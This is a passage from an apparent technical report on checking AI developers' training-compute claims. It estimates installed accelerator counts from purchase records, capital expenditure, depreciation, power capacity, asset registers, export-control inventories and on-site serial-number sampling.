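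Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion might include a later expansion of the site, or equipment other than computers. An expansion is plausible, because in September 2025 the partners announced another 600 megawatts at a separate site in Abilene, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). That would bring the total to 1.8 gigawatts, which might be barely enough for 800,000 GPUs.

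For the original site, 400,000 GPUs is the better estimate. A checker trying to prove that a claim is impossible should allow for more, but no more than about 577,000, which is all that 1.2 gigawatts could run if cooling used no power. Oracle could have bought others, but it would have had to run them elsewhere. The difference between 400,000 and 800,000 matters because the extra 400,000 GPUs, at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations a day, more than three times the EU threshold. An itemised invoice would settle the question if it defined its units. Nvidia's chief executive has counted each B200 as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, and by that convention 400,000 modules would be 1.6 million GPUs.

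### From the supplier's sale to a working cluster

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its customer. If that customer is a server builder, someone still has to assemble, ship, install and connect the servers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reported in November 2026 that US regulators were investigating the company's accounting. The focus of the investigation was unclear, but the investigation is another reason to prefer shipping documents to booked revenue.

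The best figures on the delay come from CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. In its presentations for the first two quarters of 2025, it indicated a gap of about three months between buying chips and earning revenue from them. This is roughly consistent with the launch dates, since Nvidia first booked meaningful B200 revenue in the last quarter of 2024 and CoreWeave made its GB200 racks generally available in February 2025.

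Epoch AI assumes, on weaker evidence, that the gap shrank to about five weeks by the end of 2025. It argues that CoreWeave was growing so fast that holding a full quarter's chips in storage would have tied up billions of dollars. It also cites management's statement that CoreWeave deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the data centres. But those weeks are counted from when CoreWeave got access, and the chips may have arrived earlier. Nvidia warns that customers may postpone purchases because they have nowhere to install the hardware.

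For 10,000 GB200s, the difference between five weeks and three months is about 560,000 chip-days. At full 16-bit speed, that is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than California's threshold. Without an installation record, five weeks is the safer assumption for an upper bound, and a checker who knows the building was ready should allow even less time.

Very large orders arrive in stages, so no single delay applies to the whole order. Part of the Abilene campus was running by September 2025, four months after the newspaper report, and Epoch AI estimates that it had about 100,000 Blackwells at that point. By March 2026 it had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 200,000 Blackwells. The 400,000-GPU phase was still unfinished in April. Counting all 400,000 from the summer of 2025 would have overstated the site's capacity by a factor of two or more for most of a year.

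### Why purchases are not the same as stock

A complete set of purchase records shows how many chips a company has bought. To work out how many it owned on a particular day, the checker has to subtract those it had sold, returned, scrapped or lost by then. Export records have the same limitation. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is on site now.

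Breakdowns only slightly affect a chip count based on delivery records. In one fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year, which would be 45 a year in a fleet of 10,000. Each replacement may produce a second delivery record for the same slot in a server. Retirement affects the count more. CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that it retired about half of them the following year, but its old invoices would still list all 17,000.

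Cumulative purchases can still serve as an upper bound on the number of chips a developer owns. The bound leaves out rented chips and gets looser as the company ages. It also depends on having every invoice, including those from before the developer was well known and those addressed to subsidiaries.

US rules generally don't require companies to keep inventory logs of exported chips. An exception is operators authorised as Data Center Validated End Users, who must keep these logs and report to the government twice a year. A checker can start with these operators' dated inventories and test them against the purchase documents.

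## Estimating installed chips from published accounts

A researcher can estimate how many chips a company has from its published accounts. Capital expenditure (capex) gives an estimate of the chips it bought in a period, and depreciation gives one of the chips in service. Companies almost never say how much of either figure relates to AI chips, so both estimates involve some guessing about the mix of equipment and its price.

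### From capital expenditure to chips

The checker multiplies capital expenditure by the share spent on servers, then by the share of server spending that went on AI servers. The checker then divides the result by the cost per installed chip to get the number of chips. The cost per installed chip includes the chip's share of the cost of the server, rack and network around it.

Microsoft discloses enough to estimate how many AI chips it buys. Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for the quarter that ended in June 2026 and said that roughly two thirds, or about $27 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. It didn't say how the money was divided between the two, so the checker has to assume a range for the share spent on AI servers. If that share was 50% to 80%, and the servers cost $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, Microsoft bought between 270,000 and 550,000 chips in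 the quarter.

For a company that doesn't publish the server share, the checker can take one from a cost model of a new AI data centre. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 for each of Nvidia's Rubin chips including its server, $15 million per megawatt for the building, and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. At 3,000 watts per chip, servers make up about 60% of the total, or 56% if the building and power supply also have to cover cooling. This is slightly below Microsoft's two thirds, but a company filling buildings it already owns will spend a higher share on servers.

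The Goldman Sachs price also shows how the last step can go wrong when chip generations change. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and in July 2026 Microsoft was still preparing to deploy it. Once Rubin chips make up most of its purchases, the same $27 billion will buy only 170,000 to 270,000 of them, though each will be faster. Microsoft also said higher component prices had added to its spending, so part of its capex growth bought no extra hardware.

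Comparing companies is harder still, because some include finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) in capex and others don't. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds up cash spending and new finance leases from each company's financial filings. On that basis, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and their spending had grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 came out. For Microsoft's June quarter, the choice of definition makes a difference of about 13%, since the company paid only $35.8 billion in cash.

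### From depreciation to chips

Most companies spread a server's cost evenly over its useful life, so the checker can multiply one year's depreciation by the number of years in that life to get the original cost, then convert it into chips as before.

Suppose a company reports $6 billion of server depreciation a year and a useful life of five to six years. Its servers cost $30 billion to $36 billion. If AI servers make up 50% to 80% of that cost, they cost $15 billion to $28.8 billion. At $40,000 to $50,000 per installed chip, the company has 300,000 to 720,000 chips.

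Setting every input to its midpoint gives an estimate of about 477,000. The table shows how much the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their midpoints.

| Input | Range | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 5 to 6 years | 433,000–520,000 |
| Cost per installed chip | $50,000 to $40,000 | 429,000–536,000 |
| AI share of server cost | 50% to 80% | 367,000–587,000 |
| All three together | | 300,000–720,000 |

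The AI share causes more than half of the spread and is the input with the least evidence. Companies publish the useful lives they assign to their servers, and analysts track prices, but hardly anyone reports how much of a server fleet is for AI.

Even a 50% AI share may be too high for a company with many ordinary servers. In January 2024 Meta said that it planned to buy 340,000 H100-class chips that year and to end it with computing power equal to 600,000 of them, though Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it reached that total. At $35,000 each, 600,000 would have cost $21 billion, about 31% of the $68.4 billion that Meta reported in its accounts as the cost of its servers and network equipment at the end of 2024. The true share was higher because older chips cost more for the same computing power, but it was probably still below half.

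The share of new purchases going to AI is much larger. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta spent roughly $26 billion with Nvidia in 2025, while the total cost of its servers and network equipment rose by $29.6 billion. The comparison is loose, because the rise is net of equipment that Meta retired and some of the Nvidia hardware was probably not yet installed. But it suggests that a checker should estimate the AI share separately for each year's purchases instead of applying one percentage to the whole fleet.

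An upper bound uses the longest plausible life and the lowest plausible price, and counts every server as an AI server. In the example this gives 900,000 chips. If they were all GB200s, they could do 1.7 × 10^28 operations in 90 days at full 16-bit speed, which is about 170 times California's threshold, so a checker will rarely be able to refute a claim with a bound this high.

The method gives stronger evidence against claims by small companies. If a company has a stable fleet, $20 million of yearly server depreciation and a five-year server life, its servers cost $100 million. That would buy at most about 2,800 GB200s at $36,000 each. In 100 days at full 8-bit speed, they could do 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or roughly double that with 4-bit arithmetic. If the company claimed to have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in that time, it must have used somebody else's chips or got the number wrong.

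### Growth and unfinished projects

Published depreciation often covers buildings and other equipment as well as servers, so the original cost of the servers is a better starting point when a company publishes it. Amazon (2026) lists servers and networking equipment with an original cost of $172.5 billion at the end of 2025, up from $113.2 billion a year earlier. Meta's equivalent figure was $98.0 billion.

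The depreciation method underestimates the year-end equipment of a fast-growing company, because a year's depreciation reflects the average amount in service during the year. By these numbers, if purchases arrived evenly through 2025, the average was about 17% below the year-end figure for Amazon and 15% below it for Meta. Multiplying the last quarter's depreciation by four removes most of this error.

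Assets under construction cause a larger gap between the two routes. A company includes them in capex as it spends the money but doesn't depreciate them until they are ready for use. Amazon had $71.7 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, and Meta had $50.5 billion, almost double the year before. Much of this is probably unfinished buildings, but it may also include servers not yet switched on. Neither company gives a breakdown.

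Depreciation is the better guide to the number of working chips, while capex is safer for estimating an upper bound. The delay between receiving chips and using them may be getting shorter at Microsoft, which says it almost halved that time for new GPUs in its largest regions over its last fiscal year.

Fully depreciated servers that are still running create the opposite problem. Amazon's $172.5 billion includes their original cost, but an estimate based on Amazon's depreciation would miss them.

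### Changes of useful life

A company can change its depreciation substantially without buying or selling any servers. In Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Amazon raised the useful life of its servers from five years to six in 2024. In January 2025 it cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years, citing the pace of progress in AI. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* put the effect at an extra $1.4 billion of depreciation that year. In the same month, Meta (2025) raised the useful life of certain servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. A checker who looked only at depreciation might wrongly think that Amazon had added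 servers and Meta had scrapped some.

Using the new useful life doesn't completely fix the problem, because companies apply these changes only to future years. They spread the cost they haven't yet depreciated over the time remaining.

For example, a company might depreciate a $300,000 server over six years. After two years it has charged $100,000, leaving $200,000. If it then cuts the server's life to five years, it must charge that $200,000 over the next three years, or about $66,700 a year. Multiplying that annual charge by five gives an original cost of $333,000, which is 11% too high. If the server is already four years old when the company makes the change, it charges the last $100,000 in a single year, and the same calculation gives $500,000.

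Raising the useful life has the opposite effect. If a company raises a two-year-old server's life from five years to five and a half, the estimate is about $283,000, or 6% too low. These errors shrink as the company replaces its older servers. Amazon's are hard to correct because it hasn't said what share of its fleet it moved to the shorter life.

Expected resale value can also lower the estimate. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that companies depreciate only the part of the cost they don't expect to recover when they dispose of the equipment. If a company expects to sell a $300,000 server for $60,000, multiplying the server's annual depreciation by its useful life gives $240,000, so the checker misses a fifth of the cost.

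Useful lives became controversial in late 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming servers last longer than they do. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, partly because companies with different replacement plans can reasonably use different lives for similar equipment. The National Law Review points out that US accounting rules treat a revised life as a change in estimate, not the correction of an error.

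The dispute over profits matters little for counting chips, because the companies bought the same hardware either way. The checker should multiply annual depreciation by the useful life the company actually used, even if it seems too long. In the earlier example, using a pessimistic three years instead would cut the estimated server cost from at least $30 billion to $18 billion and reduce the chip count accordingly.

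Burry's argument matters more for later years. If he is right, companies will retire chips sooner than their depreciation schedules suggest, and a checker who relies on those schedules will count chips that are no longer in use. Early retirements can also distort the estimate for the current year. In late 2024 Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Multiplying those charges by a useful life of five or six years would add around $5 billion of servers to the estimate when Amazon was actually reducing its stock of older equipment.

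### Parts of a server

Cooper is more concerned about a difference between accounting rules. International standards (IFRS) require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately if the parts have different useful lives, but US rules (US GAAP) don't.

Suppose a $300,000 server contains $200,000 of accelerators that the company will replace after four years and $100,000 of other equipment that will last eight. Under IFRS, the company would depreciate the two parts separately, charging $50,000 a year for the accelerators and $12,500 for the rest. A checker with access to those two lines could multiply $50,000 by four to get the cost of the accelerators. Under US GAAP, the company could depreciate the whole server over five years at $60,000 a year, and the checker could not work out the cost of the accelerators from that figure.

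The five big American cloud companies report under US GAAP, so even their internal records may not contain this information. IFRS would help an auditor more than an outside researcher, though, because companies that follow it still combine their assets into broad categories in their published accounts.

### Microsoft's change in 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft announced that it was extending the useful life of its data-centre and office buildings, but not its servers, from 15 years to 25. This change barely affects profits in the first year, but it lowers reported capex. With longer building lives, more of Microsoft's leases on future data centres will count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capex, and fewer as finance leases, which it includes.

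As a result, Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion, according to CFO Dive, although the company said its investment plans hadn't otherwise changed. A checker who applied the two-thirds server share to both forecasts would conclude that Microsoft had cancelled $10 billion of servers, or about 220,000 chips at $45,000 each. It had probably cancelled none, since its finance leases are mainly for large data-centre sites. A checker can avoid this mistake by subtracting the finance leases, which came to $5.6 billion in the June quarter, before estimating the server share.

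### Why Google and Amazon are harder to estimate

Capex is most informative for Microsoft and Meta, because they have relied mainly on Nvidia for their AI chips and have only small chip programmes of their own. Epoch AI uses capex to test the estimates it has made by dividing Nvidia's sales among Nvidia's buyers.

Analysts put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 at around 21% and Meta's at around 11%. Epoch AI converted these shares to dollars and compared them with each company's capex. Nvidia's portion of the capex grew quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, as expected with AI taking up more of the companies' budgets. But if Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's portion of Meta's capex would have fallen, even though AI was probably driving most of the growth in Meta's spending. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about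 13%.

Epoch AI also sketched a calculation directly from capex, without starting from the analysts' shares. It got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft in 2025, compared with its final estimates of 13% and 21%. Epoch AI considers the two sets of figures consistent, and they are close enough to rule out a gross error. But even for Microsoft, one of the two companies for which this method works best, the three-point difference represents about $6 billion of Nvidia's roughly $200 billion in data-centre revenue that year, or more than 130,000 chips at $45,000 each.

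Google's capex in 2025 was about $90 billion, compared with $110 billion for Microsoft and $72 billion for Meta, but much of it went on data centres for its own TPU chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on the TPUs themselves and probably several times that on everything around them. This is more than enough to explain why Google could spend $18 billion more than Meta in total while buying less from Nvidia, though it doesn't show exactly how much Google bought from Nvidia.

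TPUs also cause errors in the last step of the calculation. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, which puts the cost of each at only about $6,000 before the server and network. Dividing Google's chip spending by the price of an Nvidia system would miss most of its chips.

Amazon spends more than any of the others, but a large minority of its capex goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Its list of assets separates servers and networking equipment from buildings. This equipment made up only 32% of the original cost of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, compared with 42% for Meta. The accounts don't show how that 32% is divided between ordinary cloud servers, Nvidia systems and Amazon's own Trainium chips.

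Microsoft's installed chips may also become harder to estimate. The company said in July 2026 that it was scaling up its own Maia 200 chip, which now runs OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's.

### CoreWeave's chips and power

CoreWeave is a better test of these methods than any of the tech giants because it does little besides rent out AI chips, nearly all from Nvidia, and has disclosed both its chip count and its available power. In testimony to the US Senate, it said that at the end of 2024 it was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, with about 360 megawatts of active power.

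A known chip count makes it possible to check the cost per chip. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* valued the GPUs at around $7.5 billion and estimated that turning them into working systems cost on the order of $15 billion. If the $15 billion includes the GPUs, that is $60,000 for each of the 250,000 chips. A checker who knew only the $15 billion and divided it by $40,000 to $50,000 would have estimated 300,000 to 375,000 chips, which is 20% to 50% too many. The $15 billion is an outside estimate, but it suggests that $50,000 per chip may be too low once a company has paid for networking, storage and everything else.

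Epoch AI used power instead of prices. CoreWeave ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power, and during 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Almost all the new GPUs were H100s or H200s. As a check, Epoch AI took the power rating of a server with those GPUs, added 14% for other equipment, and got 1,454 watts per GPU.

In 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts but continued to publish its power capacity, which was 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts at the end of the four quarters. To convert the 490 megawatts added that year into chips, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave had bought the same mix that Nvidia was selling to everyone outside China, and allowed for the delay before installation. For the newer chips it used 2,080 watts per B200, as it had for Abilene, and 2,258 per B300.

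Epoch AI estimated from 10,000 simulated runs that CoreWeave added between 237,000 and 258,000 GPUs in 2025, bringing its working fleet to about 497,000 at the end of the year. Epoch AI put that fleet at 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

The interval is narrow because the simulation varies Nvidia's sales figures, the delay and the power per chip, but always assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as other customers. The 490 megawatts would have been enough for about 333,000 chips if CoreWeave had installed only H100s, or 217,000 if it had installed only B300s. Neither extreme is realistic, but the power figures alone would allow a fleet of anywhere from 467,000 to 583,000 chips.

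As a check, Epoch AI estimated how much revenue the fleet should have earned. It assumed that H100s and H200s rented for $2 an hour and newer chips for $3, that customers paid for 80% of the available hours, and that new chips came into service steadily through each quarter. The estimate was $4.93 billion, with a 90% interval of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. Actual revenue was $5.1 billion, which is within that interval, and CoreWeave (2026) also reported reaching $5 billion in annual revenue.

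The match is good, but it isn't a strong test of the 2025 estimate. The 250,000 chips that CoreWeave had already disclosed would have earned about $3.5 billion on these assumptions, or 71% of the predicted revenue. If Epoch AI's estimate of the chips added in 2025 were wrong by a fifth, the predicted revenue would change by only about 6%, which a slightly different rental price could offset.

Epoch AI also compared CoreWeave with the Abilene data centre, which has an estimated 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% below the main estimate. This is only a partial check, because the Abilene figure is also an Epoch AI estimate.

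CoreWeave probably also had chips in storage at the end of 2025, waiting for data centres that would open early the next year. Epoch AI estimates that 79,000 chips were in storage and that the total stock was about 520,000, with an interval of 507,000 to 534,000. That total is inconsistent with the other figures, since 497,000 installed chips plus 79,000 in storage is 576,000.

The total looks more reliable than the 79,000. Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to add 145 to 200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 and to have already bought the chips for about 40% of that. That 40% would power roughly 32,000 B200s and B300s, which would bring the stock to 529,000, inside the published interval. The 79,000 is close to the number of chips the whole quarter's new capacity could power. For a claim about training in 2025, the checker should use the working fleet of 497,000, because the chips in storage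 had no power.

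## Reading a fixed-asset register of accelerators

An auditor with access to a developer's books can use the fixed-asset register instead of estimating the accelerator fleet from spending or electricity use. But the register often lacks details needed to check claimed training compute.

The finance register might record the 1,000 H100s that arrived in 125 servers on one line: "GPU cluster, Texas", $37.5 million, in service from 1 April. The engineers' equipment database would have 1,000 rows. The table compares typical entries in the two.

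| Field | Finance register | Equipment database | Use in a compute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "GPU cluster" | Exact version of the H100 | Sets the peak rate |
| Quantity | 1 | 1,000 rows | Gives the number of chips |
| Serial number | Blank, or the server's | One per chip | Prevents double counting |
| Site | Subsidiary or cost centre | Building, rack and slot | Shows where to look for the chip |
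| In-service date | Start of depreciation | Day the server passed its tests | Starts the chip-days |
| Status | Active or disposed | Running, spare, in repair or in storage | Shows whether the chip could work |
| Retirement date | Date of the write-off | Day engineers removed it | Ends the chip-days |

The finance register is coarse because accountants have little reason to list each server separately. The servers came in one project, went into service at about the same time and have the same useful life, so 1,000 entries would produce the same depreciation charge as one. Engineers need more detail because they have to find individual chips that have stopped working.

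### Joining the two lists

The checker needs both the finance register, which ties the hardware to payments, and the equipment database, which shows what the payments bought. The two rarely share an identifier for each chip, but the checker can usually link them through the purchase order. The register entry gives the order number, the delivery note for that order lists the servers' serial numbers, and the database shows which chips are in each server.

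Suppose the finance register has the $37.5 million line and a later one for $2.4 million, and the equipment database lists 1,072 chips. At $300,000 per server, the two lines would pay for 133 servers with 1,064 chips. That leaves one server, with eight chips, that the two lines don't cover. It might be on loan from the supplier, or a research team might have charged it to its own budget. If it was in use during the claimed training run, the checker should count it.

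A line in the asset register with no matching hardware also needs an explanation. It may cover only cables and switches, or the servers may no longer be in the building.

Monitoring software may identify a chip by its position instead of its serial number. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Delta supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, identifies each GPU by its server and slot. If an engineer replaces a chip, logs kept this way list the new one under the old one's identifier. Such logs are convenient for counting chips, but an auditor can't use them to check whether a particular chip is the one on the invoice.

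### Rebuilding the stock day by day

Accountants check a register with a roll-forward, which tests whether opening stock plus additions minus disposals equals closing stock. They usually do this in dollars, but it works just as well with chip counts. The following example is for a developer that owns only H100s.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Additions | +6,000 | +8,000 |
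| Disposals | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Closing stock | 24,000 | 28,000 |

A balanced roll-forward is weak evidence on its own, because a developer can calculate the additions as whatever makes up the difference. The checker should match additions to receiving reports, and disposals to sales invoices or recycling certificates. Transfers between the developer's sites should cancel out. A large "adjustments" line usually means that somebody counted the hardware, got a different number and changed the register to match.

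Suppose the developer claims a 90-day training run from 1 March to 29 May. According to the register, 2,000 chips left service on 10 February, 6,000 started on 16 March, 4,000 left on 15 April and 8,000 started on 10 May. The checker can use these dates to work out how many chips were in service on each day of the run.

| Part of the run | Days | Chips in service | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 March | 15 | 18,000 | 270,000 |
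| 16 March–14 April | 30 | 24,000 | 720,000 |
| 15 April–9 May | 25 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 10–29 May | 20 | 28,000 | 560,000 |
| Total | 90 | | 2,050,000 |

At full 16-bit speed, 2.05 million chip-days come to 1.75 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they come to 7.0 × 10^25.

With only the quarterly totals, the checker would have to allow for every possible timing of additions and disposals. If all the additions came on the first day of each quarter and all the disposals on the last, the developer had 2.69 million chip-days. With the opposite timing, it had 1.74 million. If the developer claims 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its logs show that it trained in 16-bit, the checker can refute the claim with the dated register but not with the quarterly totals, because 2.69 million chip-days would allow 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

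The dates may be slightly wrong. Some companies start depreciation at the beginning of the month after the equipment is ready, which would move the 6,000 chips from 16 March to 1 April and remove 96,000 chip-days, or about 5% of the total. Delta's operators collect data from every GPU once a minute using Nvidia's monitoring software. If a developer keeps similar logs, the checker can use them to find the day each chip started work.

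The checker should also ask for the register as it stood during the run, including items retired since. A list of active assets printed today would leave out the 4,000 chips that were in use until mid-April. An old backup is better, because the developer made it before having any reason to adjust the entries for this check.

### Common errors and which way they push

The worst errors leave out working chips, which makes the ceiling on training compute too low. New clusters are a common cause, because accountants may keep a cluster under "construction in progress" until the whole project is finished, even if engineers have been training on the first racks for weeks. The register can also be missing servers on loan and servers bought by a subsidiary that keeps its own register.

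Old chips can disappear from the register while they are still running. Some companies automatically write off equipment at the end of its useful life, and the roll-forward then shows a disposal even though no equipment was removed. The checker should count these chips until there is evidence that they were removed.

Other errors make the ceiling too high. The register may still list servers that the company has sold or scrapped, because nobody told the accounts department. This is probably more common than a missing purchase, because suppliers chase unpaid invoices but nobody prompts a company to record a disposal.

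Chips in storage also inflate the count. A server that was used for a year and then moved to a warehouse can still be listed as "active" in the finance register and continue to depreciate there. The equipment database is more likely to show the move, and power or network logs can confirm it.

Spares are harder to classify, since they can work but usually don't contribute to the run. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 of Delta's H100s. With 2.2 hours to recover from each failure, the job needed 31 spare chips, or 5%, to stay available 99.9% of the time. With a five-minute recovery, it needed 2%. Reflection's reserve for Beam was larger, at 11% of each rack. A checker trying to prove a claim impossible should count the spares, because the developer could have used them. It makes sense to exclude them from a realistic estimate.

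Warranty replacements can lead a checker to overcount or undercount chips. The supplier usually sends the new chip free, so the accountants have no payment to record. The old serial number stays in the asset register while the new one appears in the equipment database. Adding the two lists together counts one working chip as two, and counting only the serial numbers on both lists misses it. Repair tickets solve the problem by pairing the old number with the new one.

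### How often operators replace chips

A few mismatched serial numbers are normal because operators replace faulty accelerators. On Delta, they replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they would not start up, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. Those rates, about 0.4% a year for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s, give a rough idea of how many mismatches to expect.

Six replacements are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If failures are independent, two in 146 days is compatible with a true H100 rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. For the 1,000 H100s in Texas, Delta's rate would mean about 25 changed serial numbers after three years, and the top of the range would mean about 90. If 200 had changed, the developer would need a better explanation than routine repairs. For example, the repairer may have swapped whole eight-chip boards, so that each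 failure changed eight serial numbers.

These rates also leave out replacements before Delta opened to users. During testing, the system logged a critical error about every nine minutes, compared with every 84 minutes on the A100s afterwards, and its operators replaced some of the hardware. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), covers 848 of Delta's A40 and A100 GPUs. Six of them had serious memory errors and four had failed memory repairs, mostly during testing, and the researchers think operators probably replaced them. A checker should therefore expect more mismatches in the first months after delivery.

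GPUs in other machines have failed much more often. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which *GATE* converts to roughly 0.3 failures per GPU per year. At that rate, most of the original serial numbers would be gone within three years. Titan's GPUs were several generations older, so Delta is the better guide to current hardware, but it is only one site. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) compared 10,693 GPUs in Delta and two other supercomputers and found that error rates differed more than a thousandfold. The study measured errors rather than replacements, but a difference that large is a good reason to ask for the developer's own repair records before relying on Delta's figures.

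Errors and replacements are easy to confuse, because reports about large training runs mostly describe interruptions. Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s during periods when the system recorded 14,821 critical errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s, or about 3,700 errors for each A100 replaced and 900 for each H100.

Operators clear most of these errors by resetting the chip or restarting the server. After one memory error, an H100 server was back in two minutes. Another server took 19 hours, because operators had to clear it of other jobs and reset the GPU so that it would replace a faulty row of memory with a spare. Each error ended a running job, but neither required a new chip.

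If each of the 103 recoveries in Beam's pretraining had meant a dead chip, the replacement rate would have been 28% a year, roughly 60 times Delta's. Counting raw error-log entries can be even more misleading, since one unresolved memory error on Delta in 2022 lasted 17 days and produced over a million entries.

Replacements and repairs don't change the compute ceiling much. A replacement leaves the number of chips the same, and Delta's servers were available more than 99% of the time, even counting resets and reboots as downtime. The time a large job loses when one of its chips fails belongs in the utilisation figure instead.

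### Registers that the US government can ask to see

US export rules require Data Center Validated End Users to keep inventory logs. These are foreign data centres that the US government has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created this status with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

Under that rule, operators report every 15 January and 15 July. BIS sets the exact contents in each authorisation, but the reports are supposed to include the current inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how the operator uses its computing power, and who its customers are. Operators must also let officials review the records on site. Companies that re-export chips to these data centres file their own half-yearly reports with quantities and values, so BIS can compare the two sets of reports.

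The inventory and arrival dates are enough to reconstruct the additions in a roll-forward. The disposals are less certain, because the 2024 rule doesn't expressly require a list of chips that have left. BIS could look for disposals by comparing two successive inventories, but a chip that arrived and left between them would appear in neither. Such departures should be rare, because an operator can move chips within the country only to its other approved sites and needs separate permission to re-export them.

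BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* (January 2025) fills this gap. It requires operators to report all their chips by facility every 1 February and 1 August, including those held by parent companies and subsidiaries. The reports cover chips bought, transferred and installed, those not yet installed, and those lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. Operators must keep the records for five years and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days. If these reports are accurate, a checker could use them to work out a site's chip stock almost as well as from the operator's own register.

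It is doubtful whether operators still have to file them. The supplement was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a wider rule that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The supplement was still in the published regulations in August 2026. On 19 November a new rule formally rescinded most of the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

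The Validated End User programme for data centres is older than the framework, so it may have survived the framework's rescission. Avellar and Grunewald described the inventory logs and half-yearly reports as existing duties in September 2026, but that was before the rescission. A checker should look up the current regulations and the operator's authorisation before assuming a report exists.

The November rule also creates a record of shipments. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States if the seller reports the transaction. These reports could help a checker test the additions in a register, though they wouldn't show how many chips a site still had.

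Even where reports exist, they are limited evidence. A developer that trains only in the United States has no reason to be a Validated End User. Filing a report also doesn't mean that anyone has verified it. Avellar and Grunewald consider BIS underfunded and say its technology is out of date.

### Lenders and tax offices

Lenders and tax offices may hold other versions of the register. A lender that accepts servers as security will normally want a list of them, perhaps with serial numbers and locations. Where local governments tax business equipment, the owner may have to file a yearly return showing what the equipment cost and when it was bought. Both documents are usually confidential, so the checker will probably need the developer's permission to see them.

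Loan collateral lists and property tax returns are worth requesting because a developer has an incentive to overstate its equipment to a lender and understate it to the tax office. If a developer pledged 1,000 chips to a bank, declared 600 to the tax office and listed 800 in its own register, the checker should find out which chips each document covers. The loan may include a subsidiary's servers, and the tax return may cover only one county on one day of the year. If all three documents have the same scope and date, at least two of them are wrong.

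## Counting chips on site and sampling serial numbers

A register can add up correctly and still list hardware that left the data centre a year ago. To find out, an inspector has to go there and compare the list with the machines. Even when a developer has half a million chips, checking a few dozen picked at random can be enough to show that a very large number are missing.

An inspector can start the comparison with entries in the register or with chips on site. In an existence test, the inspector picks entries from the register and looks for the chips. This catches a developer that has padded its register to make an exaggerated compute claim look possible. It also catches chips that the developer owns but has moved to an undisclosed location.

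In a completeness test, the inspector picks chips on site and looks for them in the developer's register. This catches a developer that leaves chips off the register so it can claim less training compute than it used, perhaps to stay under California's threshold. That developer would pass an existence test, because all the chips it lists are present.

### The inspection in order

The developer first commits to an inventory as of a stated date, with a serial number, building, rack and slot for every chip, before it knows which ones the inspector will check. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the company send a rack map, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the inspectors. They point out that an inspector can confirm that the right chips are present only if a record shows which chips should be there, such as the logs that Data Center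 Validated End Users keep. Even a rough total helps a little, since an inspector may be able to see that a building is too small to hold that many chips.

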